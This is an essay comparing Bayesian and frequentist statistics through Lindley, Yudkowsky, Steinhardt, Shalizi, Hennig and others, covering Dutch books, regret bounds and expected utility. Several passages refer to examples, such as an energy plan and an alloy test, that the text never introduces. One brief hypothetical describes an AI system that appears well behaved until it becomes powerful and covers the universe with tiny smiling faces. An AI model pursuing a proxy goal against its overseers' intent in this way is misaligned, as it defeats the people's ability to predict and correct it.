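Lindley (2000), in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, argued that probability is the only satisfactory measure of uncertainty. He reasoned that people can measure their uncertainty about an event by comparing it with drawing a red ball from an urn. Proportions of balls follow the rules of probability, so uncertainties measured this way do too. Lindley assumed only that it is reasonable to want to make this comparison, even if it is hard, just as people believed the moon was some definite distance away before they could measure it.

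The Dutch book argument reaches the same conclusion through betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side. Suppose a planner will pay $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if cheap energy storage arrives by 2035, and $70 for a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't. An opponent who sells the planner both tickets collects $110 and pays out $100, whatever happens. If the planner would instead buy or sell the tickets at $30 and $60, the opponent could buy both for $90 and collect $100. The planner avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to $100, just as the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to one. A similar argument, using bets that are cancelled if some condition fails, gives the rule for multiplying probabilities.

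A person who never gambles can replace the bets with a scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster's penalty for each stated number is its squared difference from 1 if the event happens and from 0 if it doesn't. The planner who states 0.4 for storage and 0.7 for no storage gets a total penalty of 0.85 if storage arrives and 0.25 if it doesn't. Stating 0.35 and 0.65 would have given a lower penalty in both cases, 0.845 and 0.245.

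The complete class theorem concerns methods rather than beliefs. Under certain conditions, for every way of turning data into decisions, there is a Bayesian way, or a limit of Bayesian ways, that does at least as well whatever the truth is. A graph of all possible tests of the alloys shows why, with the share of useless alloys passed on one axis and the share of good alloys missed on the other. The tests that nobody can improve on in both respects form the lower left edge. A company can choose between two tests by lottery, which fills in any dents in the edge, so at each point on it a straight line touches the edge without crossing it. The slope of that line gives the weights on the two errors, and therefore a prior that would lead a Bayesian to the same test.

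In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, Lindley (1987) issued the challenge that anything other methods of handling uncertainty can do, probability can do better.

### Probability as a law rather than a tool

None of these arguments requires a modeller to run Bayes' theorem on every project. In *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, uses a maze to explain the difference between laws and tools. Every maze with a way out has a shortest path, even if nobody inside can see it. A person with a poor memory may do best to follow the wall with their left hand, which gets them out of many mazes by a longer route. They would be foolish to break that rule for even one turn, but it still makes sense to ask how much longer their route is than the shortest one.

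Yudkowsky's other comparison is with engines. No heat engine can be more efficient than an ideal one running the Carnot cycle between the same temperatures. An engine that works between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half of its heat into work. Nobody can build the ideal engine, but engineers can use the limit to see how much their own engine wastes and look for the cause.

Yudkowsky likewise holds that the theorems of probability apply to every statistical tool. Anyone who breaks the rules of probability is using a strategy that some other strategy beats, whether or not they know it or have the computing power to do better. On this view, an engineer can use interval arithmetic or a p-value whenever it is convenient, and probability theory is the standard for judging how much the shortcut loses.

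This is compatible with choosing a method by task, but not with the idea that each task has its own standard of good reasoning. In the comments on machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's essay *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, Yudkowsky added that if a frequentist algorithm works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. One reader offered a possible exception, an algorithm that uses patterns of independence in data to infer which variables may influence which. A Bayesian analysis needs the probability of the data, and for some patterns the reader knew of nobody who could write it down. This practical obstacle doesn't prove that no Bayesian explanation exists.

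### What the betting argument assumes

Benhaiem (2024), in *My Statistics is Better than Yours*, lists three value judgements behind the Dutch book argument: losing money is bad, degrees of belief are dispositions to bet, and belief guides action. Few people would reject the first. The second is more doubtful, because the argument requires the planner to name one price for each ticket at which they would either buy or sell it. An engineer who would buy a ticket at 20 cents but sell it only at 50 cents avoids every sure loss without settling on one probability for the event. Lindley acknowledged that some writers had studied the axioms carefully and still objected to them. He praised the critique by Peter Walley, who developed a theory of lower and upper probabilities like those implied by the engineer's two prices.

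Many people behave like that engineer. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People typically prefer to bet on the first urn, whether they win on red or on black. If their preferences came from probabilities, they would have to think red and black were each less than 50% likely in the second urn, but the two probabilities must add up to 100%. Benhaiem notes that this observation can't refute a theory of how people ought to choose. A Bayesian can call the preference a mistake. But a person who wants to avoid bets they know little about can describe the preference with lower and upper probabilities, and the Dutch book argument gives them no reason to change it.

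Steinhardt argues that avoiding sure losses is a low priority. A trader whose program is about to make thousands of dollars doesn't delay it to check that no subset of its trades loses money. The statistician John Nelder wrote in a reply to Lindley, reprinted in *Philosophy of Statistics* (2012), that "we can be coherent and wrong". For example, a planner whose prices are $1 and $99 is immune to a Dutch book, even if cheap storage is almost certain to arrive.

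Yudkowsky replied to Steinhardt that a method which allows sure losses must give some wrong answers, even with unlimited computing power and good prior knowledge, so it may be a good tool but can't be the correct principle. This is fair, but coherence, the requirement to avoid sure losses, only rules out some sets of beliefs. A trader can't use it to work out which of the remaining sets will make money.

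### Problems that arrive without a list of hypotheses

A Bayesian calculation also needs a list of possible hypotheses, and the blogger nostalgebraist objects that real problems rarely come with one. The theorems assume that a person who knows about a hypothesis also knows how it relates logically to all the others, but people usually discover hypotheses and the relations between them as they go along. Building a complete list takes time and money, so whether to build it is part of the decision. For nostalgebraist, citing the theorems to someone who lacks the list amounts to recommending a strategy they can't follow.

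One reply is that the theorems can still help people find mistakes. Suppose a manager thinks a project has a 60% chance of success and expects next month's review to raise that to 70% on average. For a Bayesian, today's probability must equal the average probability expected after the review, so either the 60% is too low or the manager expects too much of the review. The manager can notice the inconsistency without listing any hypotheses. Nostalgebraist accepts that probability theory may be useful in such indirect ways, but considers this a much weaker claim than its supporters usually make.

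David Chapman, a former AI researcher, argues in *Thinking about thinking* that probability is a small and fairly easy part of good reasoning. Someone trying to explain manic depression could consider every grain of sand in the world as a possible cause. Nobody does, because background knowledge rules them out before any calculation begins. Chapman thinks that finding a good description of a problem often takes most of the effort.

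Chapman's example is a robot that has to stack a red block on a green block and the green block on a blue one, moving one block at a time. If it puts red on green first, it can't then move the green block. Working out the right order is a problem of rational action that doesn't involve probability. Chapman solved the general version with mathematical logic.

Lindley would have agreed with some of this. He put more emphasis on building models than on calculating with them, and admitted that model building can't be as systematic as calculation. The software-engineering study also supports Chapman, because revising the causal assumptions changed its results more than switching to Bayesian methods did. But a Bayesian can accept that probability is a small part of reasoning and still think that nothing else should replace it there.

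*Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis* (Hennig, 2020) describes what can go wrong when the list of possibilities is too short. Suppose someone expects a sequence of 500 ones and 500 zeros and considers every order equally likely. They then see 100 ones in a row, 150 zeros and 15 more ones. Most people would bet heavily on another one. But if this person applies Bayes' theorem, they must put the chance at 385 in 735, or 52%, because their original assumption gives the order no significance and no amount of data can change it.

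Bayesians reply that the prior should leave room for other possibilities from the start. If the person had given even a one-in-a-billion probability to the idea that ones and zeros come in long runs, the 265 results would have made it almost certain. But they would have had to think of that idea in advance, along with every other kind of pattern. Hennig concludes that a prior that allowed for all of them would be extremely complicated, if not practically impossible. In practice, a modeller sees the long runs on a graph, drops the old model and starts again, a step that Bayes' theorem doesn't cover.

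### Steinhardt's guarantees without a prior

In an early essay, Steinhardt recommended Bayesian methods when a good prior is available and good average performance is enough, and frequentist methods when no good prior is available or the user needs a guarantee. His deliberately more one-sided *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* argues that the complete class theorem is of little practical use because it identifies a class of methods but gives no way to choose among them.

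A simple example supports him. An engineer who always estimates a failure rate as 0.9, whatever the tests show, is using a Bayesian method, because someone already certain that the rate is 0.9 would do the same. No other method does at least as well for every true rate, because this one makes no error if the rate is 0.9, yet nobody should use it. Lindley agreed that the theorem doesn't select a single method, and thought the modeller's own prior does. But this is little help to a modeller who has no prior they trust.

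Steinhardt prefers guarantees that need no prior. Suppose a gambler sees the bets of many advisers before each horse race, and a bet costs between 0 and 1 depending on the result. The gambler starts by trusting all advisers equally, lowers the weight of each one in proportion to its losses, and spreads the next bet according to the weights. The gambler's regret is the gambler's total loss minus that of the best adviser. For N advisers and T races, a standard version of this method keeps the regret below

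√(T × ln N / 2).

With a billion advisers, the regret is at most 102 after 1,000 races, or about 0.10 per race, and at most 0.01 per race after 100,000 races. These bounds hold even if an opponent fixes the races or the advisers copy one another.

The guarantee is only relative to the best adviser, though, so if all billion advisers know nothing about horses, the gambler will do about as badly as the best of them. In that respect the list of advisers is like a Bayesian's list of hypotheses. The two methods also coincide if the loss for a forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual winner, because the corresponding method is then Bayes' theorem with equal prior probability for each adviser.

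Yudkowsky doubted that guarantees of this kind would hold when conditions change. He imagined an AI system that produces smiles by making people happy until it becomes powerful enough to cover the universe with tiny smiling faces instead. Its good record would not help anyone predict that change. Steinhardt answered that nobody can guarantee anything without assumptions, and that a Bayesian deals with such cases only by giving them a low prior probability. Both criticisms are right. The regret formula also assumes that the loss on any single race is at most 1, so it doesn't protect against a disaster that exceeds this limit.

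### Can a Bayesian be unsure of a probability?

*On the Certainty of the Bayesian Fortune-Teller* (2009), by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, comments on a book by Riccardo Rebonato about risk management in finance. Rebonato ridiculed banks for calculating extreme losses to four significant figures from five years of data, and recommended Bayesian methods partly because they show how uncertain such numbers are. Shalizi agreed about the banks but thought Bayesian methods were the wrong remedy.

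A Bayesian who is uncertain which hypothesis is true predicts an event by averaging its probability over all the hypotheses, which gives one exact number. An engineer who starts with a uniform prior and sees 20 parts pass their tests gives the next part a 1 in 22 chance of failing, or about 4.5%. An engineer with the same prior who sees 99 failures in 2,198 tests also gets exactly 1 in 22. The second engineer has far more evidence, but both should pay the same for a ticket that pays out if the next part fails. According to Shalizi, a person might sensibly be more cautious in the first case, but Bayesian decision theory doesn't allow this if the payoff depends only on whether the part fails.

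Bayesians reply that the difference appears as soon as more than one part matters. If each engineer ships 100 parts, the probability of more than ten failures is about 11% for the first engineer and under 1% for the second, because the first engineer's failure rate might be high for the whole shipment. The first engineer also has more to gain from further tests. For a single bet, Bayesians accept the conclusion, since a 4.5% chance of losing is the same risk however one arrives at it.

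Shalizi's objection still applies to how people report results. A bank that publishes one loss limit doesn't show whether the limit is based on five years of data or fifty. Shalizi would use a confidence interval for the limit. He writes, "Unlike coherence, coverage connects you to reality." With few data and weak assumptions, the interval may be too wide to act on. Shalizi takes that as a sign that the bank doesn't know enough to discuss such rare events, but the bank still has to decide how much capital to hold.

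### Positions in between

Rubin proposed using Bayesian methods to draw inferences, for coherence, and frequentist methods to evaluate them, for coverage. This approach is often called calibrated Bayes. Suppose an engineer has records of 1,000 earlier types of component that each passed 20 tests without a failure, and whose true failure rates later became clear in service. If the uniform prior suited these components, about 50 of them would have rates above the limit of 0.133. If the true rates had instead followed a Beta(1, 19) distribution, with an average of 5%, only about 4 would. In that case, the engineer would learn that the prior was too pessimistic and could change it for the next component. In *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations*, Gelman calls frequentist evaluation "the only game in town" for comparing methods.

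The two parts can conflict. A strict subjective Bayesian chooses the prior before seeing the data, and a long-run frequency that looks wrong is no reason to revise it. Gelman revises models when they fit badly, which is more useful in practice but gives up the claim that coherence alone is enough. For a plant that operators will build only once, there may not be 1,000 earlier cases to check.

Hennig suggests that both frequentists and Bayesians take their models too literally. Under his "frequentism-as-model", a statistician can treat an experiment as if it could be repeated forever without believing that a true probability exists in the world. A prior is a model too, since no one's beliefs are as precise and consistent as a probability distribution. Hennig would judge both models by how well they serve their purpose, not by whether they are true.

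This allows a statistician to be a frequentist when analysing a drug trial and to use degrees of belief when calculating the probability that a suspect is the murderer. Hennig requires the meaning of probability to be clear within each analysis. The manufacturer in the alloy example would meet this condition and still have a bad pair of tests, so clarity does not answer Lindley's argument.

French uses non-Bayesian methods to explore data, when scientists don't yet know what causes what, and to check how a model's predictions differ from the data. He uses Bayesian methods once scientists understand a problem well enough to build a model and want to confirm a hypothesis. His reason is partly psychological. A Bayesian analysis shows scientists what an ideally rational colleague would conclude in a simplified world, and they can then judge how closely that world resembles their own. A p-value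 only presents the data in an informative way and leaves scientists to interpret it, which they often do badly.

French also rejects Lindley's claim that probabilities can describe every uncertainty. For instance, an analyst has to judge at some point that a model is good enough. A probability that this judgement is wrong would come from another model, which the analyst would then have to judge as well. French would describe such uncertainties in words alongside the posterior. His division of labour is sensible for scientific research, where there is usually time for a second study. It is less helpful to a bank or a government that has to act on its exploratory results.

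### Who decides what counts as doing well?

Choosing a method by task requires a standard for how well the method did the task. Frequentist methods will usually do well if the standard is coverage, Bayesian methods if it is average performance under a good prior, and maximin methods if it is the worst outcome. Anyone who advises matching the tool to the challenge leaves the choice of standard to whoever sets the challenge, and that person may not have thought about it.

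French drops Lindley's view that every uncertainty should be given a probability, but keeps his view that people should choose the option with the highest expected utility. Utility need not be proportional to money. A firm worth $10 million can reasonably refuse a coin toss that would either win it $12 million or bankrupt it, even though the average result is a gain of $1 million. Expected utility can account for much of the caution that people express with worst-case rules in this way.

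Yudkowsky prefers to support this standard with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Under the theorem, people choose as if they were maximising expected utility when their preferences meet three conditions. First, they can rank all their options, including lotteries, without preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Second, their preference between two options stays the same if each is mixed with the same third option in a lottery with the same odds. Third, no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. Someone who turns down a vague bet because they can't rank it fails the first condition.

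Expected utility has a practical advantage over maximin because it can be used to put a price on information. In the energy example, a government that gives cheap storage a 50% chance of arriving chooses the mixture, at an expected cost of 52 billion. If it could find out in advance whether storage would arrive, it would choose the cheapest option in each case, and the expected cost would fall to 47.5 billion. It should therefore pay up to 4.5 billion for the answer. Under maximin the answer is worth nothing, because the worst case costs 55 billion with or without it. Under minimax regret the answer does have value, because it would reduce the largest regret from 6 billion to zero.

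But expected utility needs a probability for storage, and the experts disagreed about that. It is also a theory for one decision maker, while a challenge involves at least two. A drug company and the FDA have different information and different things to lose, and the theory doesn't require either to adopt the other's prior. The FDA's draft guidance lets a company either weigh the harms of the two mistakes, which applies expected utility, or keep to the usual 2.5% limit on the chance that a useless drug passes.

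A Bayesian can defend the 2.5% rule too. A regulator who expects companies to submit flattering priors could calculate that a fixed limit on errors will lead to better decisions on average than judging each prior separately. This is Yudkowsky's distinction again, since the regulator uses a frequentist tool because of its expected utility. The argument works only if the regulator has some idea of how often companies would exaggerate.

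Lindley's demand for a single theory is most convincing when one party bears the results of several decisions. A manufacturer that tests one alloy with 9 specimens and another with 100 has no good reason to weigh the same two kinds of error differently in each project, whichever test it uses. But a customer who buys one alloy and a manufacturer who sells hundreds have no common average to maximise, so they have to negotiate a rule that both can check.
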